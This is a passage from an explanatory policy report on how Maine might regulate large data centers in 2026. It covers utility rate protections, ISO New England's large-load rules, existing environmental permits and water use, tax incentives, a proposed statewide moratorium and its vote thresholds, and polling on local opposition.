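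Bartlett said the PUC can already set the terms on which utilities serve a data center, review some of the transmission upgrades that a large load requires, and design rates. It also regulates gas and water utilities, which would help with a project like Sanford Woods that plans to generate its own power from natural gas. He favored special rate contracts for individual projects because data centers differ so much.

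Council members saw the appeal of special contracts. A tariff usually applies the same terms everywhere, but a data center might strain the grid in one place and use idle equipment in another. Members discussed a "cost-causer-pays" approach, in which regulators would identify each cost a data center imposes and assign it to the company. A member of the public worried that a special contract could turn into "cutting a deal" to attract a developer. That is a real risk when the negotiation is private, but the state could reduce it by making a public tariff the minimum and allowing contracts only to add protections for a particular site.

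### ISO New England's proposal for loads of 50 megawatts or more

The PUC can't set the rules for the regional transmission system. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered ISO New England and the region's transmission owners to show why their rules were adequate for large loads. FERC was concerned that the rules lacked a clear process for connecting such loads and did too little to keep them from shifting costs to other customers, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment of Large Loads* (2026). FERC issued similar orders to five other grid operators.

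ISO New England asked for more time and filed its proposal on November 13. It acknowledges in its *Large Loads Integration Key Project* that data centers "have not yet materialized in New England at scale," but says they could require special procedures when they do. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) gives the main terms, based on the operator's own summary and press release.

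The rules would apply from June 1, 2027, to a commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 60 kilovolts. An applicant would pay a $50,000 fee that it could not get back, plus a $150,000 deposit toward a study of its effects on the grid. Most studies would take 90 days. The customer would then receive one of three kinds of service:

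| Service | What it requires | When power is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Finished grid upgrades and new generating capacity to match the load | No special duty to cut back |
| Interim | Lasts seven years or until the upgrades are finished, whichever is longer | All or part of the load cuts back above $250 per megawatt-hour |
| Non-firm | Customer accepts interruptions | Same as interim |

Local prices currently exceed $250 in about 1 percent of hours, or some 88 a year. A data center on interim or non-firm service could run its own generators during those hours or reduce its computing. This would let it open before the upgrades were ready, which partly addresses the concern that a power plant takes five years to build.

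The region would also exclude interim and non-firm loads when it calculates how much generating capacity it needs, so other customers would not pay to keep power plants available for a data center that had agreed to cut back. But in the other 99 percent of hours, the data center would buy electricity like any other customer and could still raise the price.

Another rule would stop a data center from subtracting the power it generates on site from its load. A campus that needs 100 MW and generates 60 MW would count as a 100 MW load instead of 40 MW. The grid might have to supply all 100 MW if the campus's generators failed, so planning for the higher figure is safer. The rule would apply to Sanford Woods only if it connected to the grid.

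ISO New England has not finished the hardest part, the detailed rules on the new capacity that firm customers must bring, and expects to file them in 2027. FERC also has to approve the November proposal, and it might not. In October it rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for a large area from New Jersey to Illinois, to cut off large loads that did not have matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). New England's plan to make some customers cut back when prices are high could draw the same objections, although a customer could avoid that duty by qualifying for firm service.

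Even with FERC's approval, the 50 MW threshold would exclude Lewiston's 24 MW first phase. It would cover a new 82 MW data center, but Jay's mill already has a grid connection, and it is unclear whether a company taking over that connection would have to go through the new process. For projects below the threshold, protection from stranded costs would depend on what the PUC decides in its docket.

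## What the Advisory Council's draft report recommends

The Maine Data Center Advisory Council's draft report, released in the first week of December 2026, calls for thorough protections against data centers, Budion reported. Its recommendations cover energy, the environment and the economy. They would remove several incentives that developers often seek, according to Shepherd.

The draft is not binding. The public can comment until 5 p.m. on December 11, according to WGAN's *Maine's Data Center Debate* (2026), and the council can change any of it before the final report, due on January 29. It is unclear which incentives the council wants to remove, what size of project each recommendation covers, what help it offers towns, and whether it takes a position on a moratorium. The evidence the council heard over the summer is clearer, and shows which effects of a large data center Maine already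 regulates and where new rules would make a difference.

### Energy

Protecting ratepayers is mostly a job for the Public Utilities Commission, which could probably adopt exit fees or minimum charges without a new law. The Legislature could help by setting a deadline for the commission's inquiry.

In July, council members discussed requiring developers to comply with Maine's clean energy laws as well as bring their own generation, according to a recap by the Maine Data Center Advisory Council. Bringing their own generation would not guarantee compliance, since a campus like Sanford Woods could run on natural gas. Mills's executive order directs the council to consider the state's renewable energy and greenhouse gas goals, so a rule about new generation would also need to specify what kind.

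### The state permits that already apply

Maine has no environmental permit specifically for data centers. A developer needs whichever permits the site and equipment require, mostly from the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP). Staff went through these permits at the Maine Data Center Advisory Council's June 23 session, and the council published the slides.

| Subject | Existing control | When it applies |
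|---|---|---|
| Large sites | Site Location of Development Act permit | More than 20 acres disturbed, or more than 3 acres of new impervious surface such as roofs, pavement or gravel |
| Wetlands, streams and important habitat | Natural Resources Protection Act permit | Work in, on, over or next to a protected resource |
| Wells within 500 feet of a wetland, pond, stream or someone else's supply well | Groundwater permit | At least 50,000 gallons in a day or 75,000 in a week |
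| Wells farther away | Groundwater permit | At least 144,000 gallons in a day or 216,000 in a week |
| Water taken from rivers and lakes | Rules on minimum flows and water levels | Extra restrictions above 2 million gallons a day |
| Cooling water released into rivers and lakes | Discharge license | Any pollutant, including heat |
| Generators and evaporative cooling towers | Air emissions license | Evaporative towers need one; for generators it depends on fuel use and emissions |
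| Noise and light | Site law permit or local zoning | Where either one applies |

None of these triggers depends on how much electricity a data center uses.

### Water

Water supply was the top concern among the 31 people who rated environmental issues in the council's survey, averaging 4.9 out of 5. All nine issues averaged above 4, so the respondents were worried about data centers in general.

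Juliet Homer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research center, told the council that a data center uses between 0.5 million and 6 million gallons of water a year for each megawatt of computing capacity. The difference depends mostly on the cooling system. An evaporative system removes heat by evaporating water from a tower, so it constantly needs more water. Dry cooling reuses the same water in a closed loop and blows the heat away with fans, which saves water but takes more electricity.

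Here is what Homer's range means in gallons a day for several sizes of data center:

| Computing capacity | Most efficient cooling | Most water-intensive cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1,400 | 16,400 |
| 20 MW | 27,400 | 329,000 |
| 82 MW | 112,000 | 1.35 million |
| 300 MW | 411,000 | 4.9 million |

These are yearly averages. Homer's slides assume that summer demand could be one and a half to two times as high.

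The Jay project's estimated water use of 300,000 gallons a day is in the lower part of the range for 82 MW, which is believable in a cold climate. DEP's slides list the old paper mill's discharge at 26 million gallons a day, and the developer, Tony McDonald, gave a higher figure for the mill's water use. Even using DEP's lower figure, the data center would use a little over 1 percent as much water as the mill.

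The same amount of water could be a serious burden elsewhere. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used 434 million gallons in 2024, nearly a third of the water the city supplied.

Maine's well permits would cover many but not all data centers. With the most efficient cooling, a 20 MW site would pump about 192,000 gallons a week. It would need a permit only if its well were within 500 feet of a protected resource, such as a stream. A data center that buys its water from a local district generally doesn't need a withdrawal permit, so the district has to judge whether it can supply that much. Towns therefore have good reason to ask about water before they negotiate anything else.

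The extra restrictions on river and lake water would apply to few projects. Even with the most water-intensive cooling, a data center would need about 122 MW of computing capacity to use an average of 2 million gallons of water a day.

The rules for discharging cooling water are stricter. The water can contain metals, chlorine and chemicals that prevent corrosion, and state law counts heat as a pollutant. A developer who releases the water into a river needs a license with temperature limits and monthly monitoring. A developer who sends it to a sewage plant instead needs an agreement to treat it first.

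DEP takes 210 to 270 days to review a discharge license, longer than a first 180-day local moratorium. State and local reviews can run at the same time, so a short moratorium might not delay a project that needs this license.

Homer said there was little information about how much water data centers use. Requiring large ones to report their water use would be an easy improvement, and towns could add that requirement to their own ordinances without waiting for the Legislature.

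Some data centers avoid much of the water problem by using immersion cooling, as LiquidCool Solutions plans to do at Loring. Maine will ban PFAS in the cooling fluid in 2032. The Legislature could apply the ban to new data centers earlier, which would cost developers less than replacing the fluid later.

### Land, noise and backup generators

The site law permit is the broadest of the state permits. It covers stormwater, groundwater, wildlife, noise, light and whether a project fits its surroundings. Sanford Woods, at more than 1,000 acres, would almost certainly need one.

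A compact data center might stay under the 3-acre trigger for new impervious surface. Homer's slides describe large company-owned data centers of 50,000 to 100,000 square feet that draw 20 to 60 MW. A single-story building of 100,000 square feet covers 2.3 acres, which leaves about 0.7 acres for roads, parking and equipment. A two-story building with the same floor area would leave more. A project inside an existing mill, like the one Lewiston rejected, might add almost no new impervious surface.

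A data center big enough to meet LD 307's 20 MW threshold could therefore avoid the main state review. This is the clearest gap in Maine's environmental rules. To close it, the Legislature could require a site law permit for any data center above a set number of megawatts. Survey respondents asked whether the law should apply to data centers automatically. A threshold makes more sense than reviewing every data center, as Representative Melanie Sachs wanted, because that would also cover server rooms.

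The gap matters for noise, for example, because state noise limits apply only to data centers with a site law permit. Residents near other data centers depend on local zoning, and many Maine towns have no noise standards written for them. Data centers run day and night, and people living nearby hear the cooling fans and sometimes the generators. Alexander Hubbard told the council in August that most conflicts over data centers come from generator noise and construction next to homes.

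The state has more control over generator emissions. Backup diesel generators at a data center must meet Tier 4, the strictest federal emission standard for that type of engine. When DEP models a project's air pollution, it includes other nearby sources, such as a factory. But a large data center may have dozens of generators, and DEP staff listed their number among the effects that set data centers apart.

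Wetlands already have strong protection from projects of any size. Developers must avoid filling them where possible, limit the damage, and pay compensation for any that remains. Farmland has less protection, but the Legislature could start from the rules it passed in 2023 to protect farmland from solar projects. Senator Stacy Brenner recommended those rules as a model, according to News From The States.

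### Greenhouse gases and closing down

Any business that needs an air emissions license must report its greenhouse gas emissions to the Maine Department of Environmental Protection every year. Maine's target for gross emissions counts only gases released inside the state. A data center that generates its own electricity from natural gas would therefore raise Maine's total, while one that buys electricity from a natural gas plant in Massachusetts would not.

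At 300 MW, Sanford Woods would emit roughly 900,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, assuming 750 pounds per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for natural gas fuel cells. It may be unclear whether such a campus has to report its emissions, because one of the two triggers for an air license is how much fuel a site burns, and fuel cells don't burn their fuel. Requiring every large data center to report would remove that doubt.

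When a data center closes, its owner has to remove waste, drain fluids and maintain the stormwater system. Survey respondents also wanted owners to post a bond, so that money is set aside in advance in case they can't pay. Maine already requires financial guarantees from large solar farms, and the case for requiring them is at least as strong for data centers whose owners have few other assets. A bond requirement would probably also need legislation.

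### The incentives developers seek

LD 713 made new data centers ineligible for two of the usual incentives: the state's business equipment tax exemption and the Dirigo program, which gives income tax credits to businesses that invest in equipment or train workers.

The most valuable remaining incentive is probably a local property tax rebate, which Maine towns usually offer through tax increment financing. The town draws a district around a project and sets aside the tax on the value the project adds. It can return part of that money to the developer and spend the rest on approved economic development. The town council or town meeting has to approve the arrangement, and so does the Department of Economic and Community Development. Lewiston's rejected agreement included a property tax rebate.

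Evidence from other states supports limiting tax breaks. Hubbard cited research by Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, that found some states had given up about $2 million in tax for each permanent data center job. Maine faced less of this risk after LD 713, but a town competing for a project could still offer a generous rebate.

Ending tax increment financing for data centers altogether would also affect host towns' school aid, which can shrink as their taxable property grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center adds $300 million in value, the town's tax rate is $15 per $1,000, and the school formula expects $6 per $1,000:

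| | Ordinary taxation | Tax increment district, no rebate | Tax increment district, 90% rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New property tax | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Returned to developer | $0 | $0 | $4.05 million |
| Possible loss of state school aid | $1.8 million | $0 | $0 |
| Left for the town | $2.7 million | $4.5 million | $0.45 million |

The district protects the town's school aid because the state's formula leaves out the property value inside it. But the town can spend the district's tax revenue only on certain purposes, and the state has to find the $1.8 million elsewhere. The best rule for host towns would ban the rebate and keep the district, though ordinary taxation is fairer from every other town's point of view.

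### Tax revenue and jobs

The main argument for hosting a data center without subsidies is tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, collected $895 million in property tax from data centers in 2025 and has cut homeowners' tax rate ten years in a row. According to Hubbard's slides, host communities collect $8 to $26 in tax for every $1 of services a data center uses. The ratio is high because data centers add no children to local schools and few cars to the roads.

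Loudoun has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world, so no Maine town should expect the same results. But companies in Maine would also replace their servers every three to five years, which would keep the taxable value from falling as it would at an ordinary factory. After LD 713, a Maine town could tax those new servers. The revenue would stop if the company left, however, and a town that relied on it would have to raise everyone else's taxes.

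Jobs are a weaker argument for data centers because promises of thousands of permanent jobs have not held up, according to Hubbard. The jobs that exist pay well. Technicians earn $56,000 to $94,000 and facilities engineers earn $72,000 to $155,000, compared with Maine's median wage of $51,430.

Data center construction could strain the state's workforce. Maine has about 3,780 electricians, and the Jay project alone would need about 5 percent of them if a quarter of its 800 promised construction workers were electricians. Regions without training programs have brought in workers from elsewhere, and local employers have had to compete on wages. Competition on wages would be good for Maine's electricians but could make it harder to build housing.

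Developers also mention better internet service as a benefit. A data center can help if the developer pays for new fiber lines that local providers may also use. Towns that got this access had negotiated for it. The data center itself doesn't speed up home connections, because their speed depends on the line into the house.

### Agreements with host towns

A host community agreement is a binding contract in which a developer promises to give a town money or accept limits on the project. Hubbard's laboratory compiled 39 data center agreements and benefit packages. Some created community funds of $25 million to $143 million, and others capped water use, paid for fire protection or required local hiring.

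Small towns can do well in these negotiations. Byron, New York, with fewer than 3,000 people, secured about $25 million over 20 years, or more than $400 per resident per year. Some larger places got far less. Maine towns can already sign such agreements under home rule. The Legislature could make them mandatory, as some survey respondents wanted, but a developer who knows a town has to sign something may offer very little unless the law also sets a minimum payment per megawatt.

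Money offered late may not win people over. In Newton County, Georgia, residents' wells ran dry after construction began on a data center in 2018. Seven years later, a $50 million offer that came with another campus did not persuade them. The slides do not establish that the construction caused the wells to fail, but a water study before construction would have helped settle whether it did.

Secrecy can also get a project rejected. In Arizona, Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell land for a $3.6 billion campus while a nondisclosure agreement covered the details. Tucson's city council then rejected the project 7–0.

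Microsoft stopped signing nondisclosure agreements with local governments in March 2026, but Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same commitment at an Ohio legislative hearing in June. At least ten states have bills to restrict such agreements. Maine could let companies protect real trade secrets while requiring towns to publish a project's expected power use, water use and tax terms well before a vote.

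### Help for towns

Maine towns already have a useful tool, the conditional-use permit, which lets a planning board review each project and attach conditions. Loudoun County moved to a similar system in March 2025, after years of automatically approving data centers wherever zoning allowed them. According to Hubbard's slides, there were also fewer disputes in towns that had noise limits, screening and buffer distances before anyone applied. This is good evidence for writing rules early, as Bangor and Westbrook are trying to do.

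Most small towns lack the staff to write those rules. Two regional planning bodies, the Greater Portland and Androscoggin Valley councils of governments, could help, as could the Maine Office of Community Affairs. All three spoke to the advisory council in August. A state model ordinance with limits on noise, setbacks and water use would be more useful than general guidance, because a select board could adapt it in weeks. The seven towns whose pauses end on May 2 need an ordinance that specific soon after the final report.

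### Whether data centers need their own rules

The radio host Matt Gagnon raised an early objection to the draft on December 4. According to WGAN, he questioned whether the state should treat data centers differently from other industries while discussing their energy use, water use and noise. Council members had disagreed over much the same question in July.

Gagnon's objection is strong where the harm is the same whichever industry causes it. A river is harmed as much by losing a million gallons to a paper mill as to a data center, and a loud fan disturbs neighbors even if it cools a warehouse. Limits on water use and noise should therefore apply to every industry. But the site law's acreage trigger works badly for a business that can draw as much power as a small city on a few acres. A special trigger makes sense for data centers and any other industry that uses this much power on a small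 site.

If the Legislature writes special rules, it will need to decide which data centers to exempt. New York's pause exempts those that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A similar exemption in Maine would protect the University of Maine and The Jackson Laboratory, each of which has an employee on the council.

### The steps before January 29

The council's last scheduled meeting is a one-hour session on December 10, the day before the comment period ends. Unless the co-chairs add another meeting, members will not discuss the final day's comments in public. They will then have seven weeks to finish the report, which is enough time to make substantial changes if commenters identify a problem.

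Legislators do not have to wait for it. On November 12, Sen. Nicole Grohoski and Sophie Warren, then a senator-elect, had already announced a plan to regulate data centers (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*).

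## The argument over a new statewide pause

The Legislature that took office on December 2, 2026, will have at least two data center bills to consider, both from Democratic senators. Sen. Nicole Grohoski of Ellsworth has resubmitted the moratorium from LD 307, with its original end date of November 1, 2027, according to Butts. She left out the Coordination Council because the Advisory Council now exists. Because she reused the old wording, the bill probably keeps the 20 MW threshold and again lacks an exemption for Jay.

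Sen. Sophie Warren of Scarborough wants to turn the Advisory Council's key recommendations into law. She announced her bill three weeks before the council released its draft, so the bill's details may depend on the final report. Grohoski sees the moratorium as the first step, one that would give communities "breathing room" while the state works on regulations.

The Maine Monitor reported that Governor-elect Hannah Pingree has said she would sign a ban. The Monitor also uses "ban" for 180-day pauses, so she probably meant a moratorium like Grohoski's. In the spring, when she was one of five Democrats running for governor, she said she would have signed LD 307. It is unclear whether she would accept an exemption for Jay, but her remark that the town should not be a "testing ground" suggests that, unlike Mills, she would not insist on one.

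### Two-thirds, or a wait until September

With Pingree in office, a simple majority can pass a pause, but a pause that takes effect quickly needs two-thirds. Grohoski's bill has an emergency preamble, so it requires the votes of two-thirds of all elected members, or 24 of the 35 senators and 101 of the 151 House members.

Democrats hold 24 Senate seats and 90 House seats, according to WGAN's *Maine Democrats select new Attorney General as 133rd Legislature is sworn in* (2026). They could reach two-thirds in the Senate if all of them voted yes. In the House, they would need all 90 of their votes plus 11 from outside the party, and LD 307 never got more than 83 votes there. Absences would make this harder, because the House threshold stays at 101 votes however many members attend.

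A Maine law passed without a two-thirds vote takes effect 90 days after the Legislature adjourns. In odd-numbered years, state law requires the Legislature to adjourn by the third Wednesday in June (June 16 in 2027), though legislators can extend that deadline. The first row below assumes, for illustration, that Pingree signs an emergency bill on March 1.

| How the pause passes | Takes effect | Time left before November 1, 2027 |
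|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds vote, signed March 1 | March 1 | 245 days |
| Simple majority, adjournment on March 31 | June 29 | 125 days |
| Simple majority, adjournment on June 16 | September 14 | 48 days |

On the ordinary schedule, then, the pause would last just under seven weeks. LD 307 would have lasted about 15 months.

The scenario in the middle row is possible because in 2021, 2023 and 2025 Democrats passed a budget by simple majority, adjourned in March, and then returned for a special session. If they did this again, the 90 days for a pause passed before adjournment would also start in March. They would have only about two months after the council's report to pass the bill.

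Legislators could also move the end date, which takes only a majority. A 15-month pause starting on September 14, 2027, would run until mid-December 2028. That would be harder to justify than LD 307 was, because LD 307 was meant to allow time for a study that will already be finished.

The preamble may also lead to a lawsuit. Maine's constitution bars emergency bills from infringing municipal home rule, and Maine House Democrats explained that the LD 307 language would prohibit municipalities from accepting applications. A court might well reject the challenge, since home rule covers only powers that state law has not denied. Legislators could reduce the risk by limiting an emergency pause to state permits, and that narrower pause would still stop the Jay project.

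The start date matters most in Jay. JGT2 applied for state permits on November 9. If regulators take 210 to 270 days, as they do for a discharge license, they will decide between June 7 and August 6, 2027. A pause that began in March would stop them from issuing the permits. One that began in mid-September would probably come too late, although it could still delay later approvals that the data center needed to operate.

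### Whether projects move faster than rules

Rep. Melanie Sachs said she wanted to avoid the experience of other states, where the industry had grown faster than policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Sarah Woodbury of Maine Conservation Voters makes the same case for the new bill, saying she wants rules in place "instead of scrambling after the fact."

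The schedule in Jay supports those who want a pause. Work was to begin in July and could have been well under way by December if the tenant had not withdrawn. By then, the Public Utilities Commission (PUC) was not known to have ordered any new protection for ratepayers.

Critics can answer that few developers want to build in Maine. WBUR (2026) wrote that the state "isn't necessarily a destination" for AI data centers. The regional grid operator's forecast of slow growth in New England also supports this view. Fewer old mills are suitable than it may seem, because most depend mainly on hydroelectric power, which Tony McDonald, the Jay developer, says in Site Selection's *Maine Shutdown 2.0* is not reliable enough for data center investors. He has an interest in making his own site sound special, but he has also redeveloped another paper mill.

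Events since the veto also support the critics' case. Seven months on, nobody is known to have started building a data center of 20 MW or more in Maine. That was partly luck, because a company's business decision, rather than a rule, stopped the Jay project.

Existing permit requirements are another reason to doubt that projects would go ahead before new rules are ready, because the state's environmental reviews take months. But none of those reviews depends on how much electricity a data center uses, and a compact one might avoid the main review. Maine is reasonably well prepared to deal with a data center that would fill a wetland, but poorly prepared to protect other customers from having to pay for a data center's substation.

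Grohoski made a similar argument on the Senate floor in April. She said she did not oppose all data centers, but that Maine lacked the regulations to ensure a project was at least neutral for everyone it affected, according to News From The States' *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*.

The forecast of slow growth also weakens the case for a pause less than it might seem, because a pause would block almost nothing if almost nobody plans to build. Supporters can therefore treat the pause as a precaution with little downside, though the actual downside depends on the few projects it would stop.

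### Harms that cross town lines

Electricity is the clearest case for acting statewide because the host town does not bear the whole cost of serving a data center. New England's electricity prices are already among the highest in the country, as The Daily Yonder noted. Action Network's *No loopholes for Maine data centers*, a petition page supporting LD 307, put the extra cost to customers in an area stretching from the mid-Atlantic states to Illinois at $9.3 billion in a single year. New England has its own wholesale market and far fewer data centers, so the figure illustrates the risk but is a poor guide to what Maine would pay.

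Water also crosses town lines. The Androscoggin River flows past Jay and then through Lewiston, so Lewiston could be downstream of a data center even though its council rejected one in the city.

These facts support statewide rules more directly than they support a pause. The PUC can set terms for a data center in any town, and the state already licenses discharges into rivers. A pause in Maine would not stop the 200 MW project planned near Boston, which could raise prices in the wholesale electricity market that Maine and Massachusetts share.

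Supporters of a pause reply that the state does not yet have all the rules it needs, and that some are hard to add later. If a utility builds a substation under a contract with no exit fee, for example, regulators can't easily demand one afterward. That danger is real but narrow, and the PUC could deal with it by reviewing every contract for a large load until it has a standard tariff. If the PUC could not do that in time, a pause would be safer.

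### What a delay costs

Supporters describe the pause as brief and simple, but opponents think the delay itself drives companies away. Ross Connolly, a regional director at Americans for Prosperity, said in the group's *AFP Slams Maine Legislature for Job-Killing Data Center Moratorium* that the bill signaled "uncertainty and hostility toward investment" and gave up a chance to reuse old industrial sites.

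Jay provides the best evidence for the objection. The Maine Governor's Office veto letter describes the mill there as a brownfield, a property that is harder to redevelop because of its past industrial use. McDonald says the threat of delay worried Sentinel's potential customers.

A pause would cost workers much more if it ended a project than if it only postponed it. Suppose the Jay data center created 100 permanent jobs at $75,000 each, the middle of the pay range for data center technicians. A 245-day delay would cost workers roughly $5 million in wages. If the developer gave up, workers would lose about $7.5 million every year. The town would also lose the property tax, which could be worth more than the wages.

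A pause would cause heavy losses in one town, Jay, that most of Maine would not notice. Mills wanted an exemption for Jay for this reason. But Jay also has the only project above 20 MW with a known application for state permits. If the Legislature exempts it, the pause will have no known application to stop, and if not, Jay will bear nearly all of the immediate losses.

Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026) counted the Loring project among those LD 307 would have stymied. The project's developer was less worried because it planned to start far below 20 MW. A pause of several months would probably not affect a project that grows that slowly.

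Investors also have reason to doubt that a short pause will stay short. When New York's one-year pause began in July, AI advocates feared it would embolden Democrats in other states (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). Less than five months later, a bill with stringent data center regulations was on its way to Governor Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*). A developer could take that as proof that pauses lead to more restrictions, though supporters think a pause is meant to give the state time to write rules.

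New York's example weakens one complaint about LD 307, that Maine would be the only state telling the industry to stay away. Developers now have to consider the risk of being turned away in other states too.

### Leaving the choice to towns

South Dakota's governor opposed a one-year moratorium there, telling senators that such planning is best done locally, according to WTOP, a Washington news station. Power plant owners and data center developers also opposed the bill in committee, where it failed.

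Local knowledge is a good argument for letting towns choose. Jay's officials know what the mill used to take from the river and how the mill's closure affected the tax base, while a legislator from the coast may know neither. Residents also have to live with a data center's noise and construction, so it makes sense for them to decide whether the money is worth it.

Another argument, based on consent, is that a statewide pause would temporarily prevent towns that want a data center from accepting one. Towns that don't want one would keep their power to refuse, and North Berwick's ban and Wiscasset's moratorium would stay in place.

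Jay is an awkward example of local consent, though. Town and school officials hoped the project would go ahead, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center plan faces final test on ‘Veto Day’*. But the data center did not need the town's approval, and residents are not known to have voted on it. Leaving the decision to Jay therefore left it to the developer and state regulators. If legislators want towns to choose, they could require a local vote before any large data center goes ahead.

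The arguments against local control are mostly practical. At least 28 of Maine's nearly 500 municipalities have adopted a pause or ban, so about 94 percent may have neither. Existing rules apply to data centers above different size thresholds, and a developer who meets resistance in one town can try a neighboring one. Small towns have few staff to write rules, and the unorganized territories have no local government to pass them.

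Rules can reasonably differ from town to town. Eastport and Jay have different land, water and economies, so they could sensibly reach different decisions about noise or location. Uneven rules do more harm when people outside the town bear the costs, as can happen with electric bills.

It would be better for the state to set minimum protections for electricity and water, and for towns to decide whether to host a data center that meets them. Critics of a pause and many of its supporters can accept that arrangement, but they disagree about whether a project should be able to go ahead before the state's protections are in place.

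### Whether the council's draft makes a pause unnecessary

Supporters of LD 307 wanted time to study data centers and write rules. The Advisory Council has done most of the studying without a pause, and its final report is due three days before the report LD 307 would have required. Opponents can fairly argue that legislators should pass the council's recommendations instead of a moratorium.

But recommendations do not bind developers. Warren's bill still has to pass, and state agencies may then need months to write detailed regulations. Until they finish, a project could get its permits under the current rules. So although the draft weakens the argument that Maine needs a pause to study data centers, supporters can still argue that the state needs one to adopt new rules.

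Under the 90-day rule, Grohoski's and Warren's bills would take effect on the same day if both pass by simple majorities in the same session. The pause would then cover only the period in which agencies write their regulations. It would need a two-thirds vote to also cover the months before Warren's bill takes effect.

A pause also matters more for some recommendations than for others. The Legislature can often remove an incentive, as the draft proposes, after a project has its permits. LD 713 did this for data centers that begin operations after a set date. It is much harder to move a building away from a neighbor's house once it is built, or to get collateral from a company that has already signed its contract.

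A sensible new pause would therefore be short and able to end early. Several of Maine's local moratoria expire as soon as the town adopts new rules. A state pause could likewise end when the PUC has a tariff for large loads and the state has closed the gap in its site review, or on a fixed date if that comes first. That would give developers who want certainty a reason to help finish the rules.

If Grohoski can't get two-thirds support, her bill as announced would add little. Legislators would do better to focus on Warren's bill and ask the PUC to protect ratepayers in the meantime.

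### What the polls asked

The best available survey of Maine opinion is the University of Massachusetts Lowell's *Survey of Maine Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026). YouGov interviewed 650 likely voters for it from May 13 to 26, 2026, starting about three weeks after the veto. The margin of error is 4.9 percentage points.

The survey asked how much respondents would support or oppose "an AI data center being built in your community." Overall, 51 percent were strongly opposed and 21 percent somewhat opposed. The table combines the strong and moderate answers from Cluverius and Castro Cornejo's full published results.

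| Group | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 28% | 72% |
| Democrats | 14% | 86% |
| Republicans | 45% | 55% |
| Independents | 23% | 76% |
| Income under $50,000 | 15% | 84% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 42% | 58% |

Opposition to data centers was stronger than opposition to an immigration detention center in the respondent's community, which 61 percent opposed. It was strongest among people with the lowest incomes, who might be expected to care most about new jobs but may also worry more about their electric bills. The survey did not cover respondents' reasons.

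These figures do not measure support for a moratorium. Someone could oppose a data center nearby and still think Jay should be free to have one. The question also did not mention size, taxes or jobs, and the words "AI data center" may have led some people to answer based on their feelings about AI. A question about a small data center in an empty mill might have produced a different result.

After the veto, Mainebiz asked its readers, *Would a data center benefit your local economy?* Of 223 votes, 51 percent were no and 28 percent were yes. Readers chose whether to take part, so the poll shows little about Maine as a whole. Still, one might have expected a business publication's readers to view data centers more favorably.

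A poll by the energy news site Heatmap asked about a moratorium on new data centers, though apparently not in Maine specifically. Rural voters were almost 10 points more likely to support one than suburban and urban voters. The local votes on November 3 are the closest Maine has to a direct measure of support, and they cover only eight towns.

Even if every Democrat supports her, Grohoski needs votes from 11 of the 61 House members who are not Democrats, so the poll results for Republicans matter most to her. The 55 percent opposition among Republican voters gives her a chance to win those votes, although the margin of error is larger for a single party and the true split could be close to even. O'Connor reported that Dover-Foxcroft, which considered a six-month pause in September, is a conservative town.

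Anthony Elmo of Good Jobs First told Inside Climate News (*Maine Presses Pause on Large Data Centers*) that he had seen people in both parties oppose data centers, especially specific projects. But he thought Democratic states were the most likely to restrict data centers, partly because Republicans tend to be skeptical of regulation. A Republican who would oppose a local data center might still vote against a statewide pause.

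An exemption for Jay might win some Republican votes, but it could also lose Grohoski votes in her own party. In April, at least 50 or so of the House members who backed the pause voted against Sachs's proposal for an exemption process.
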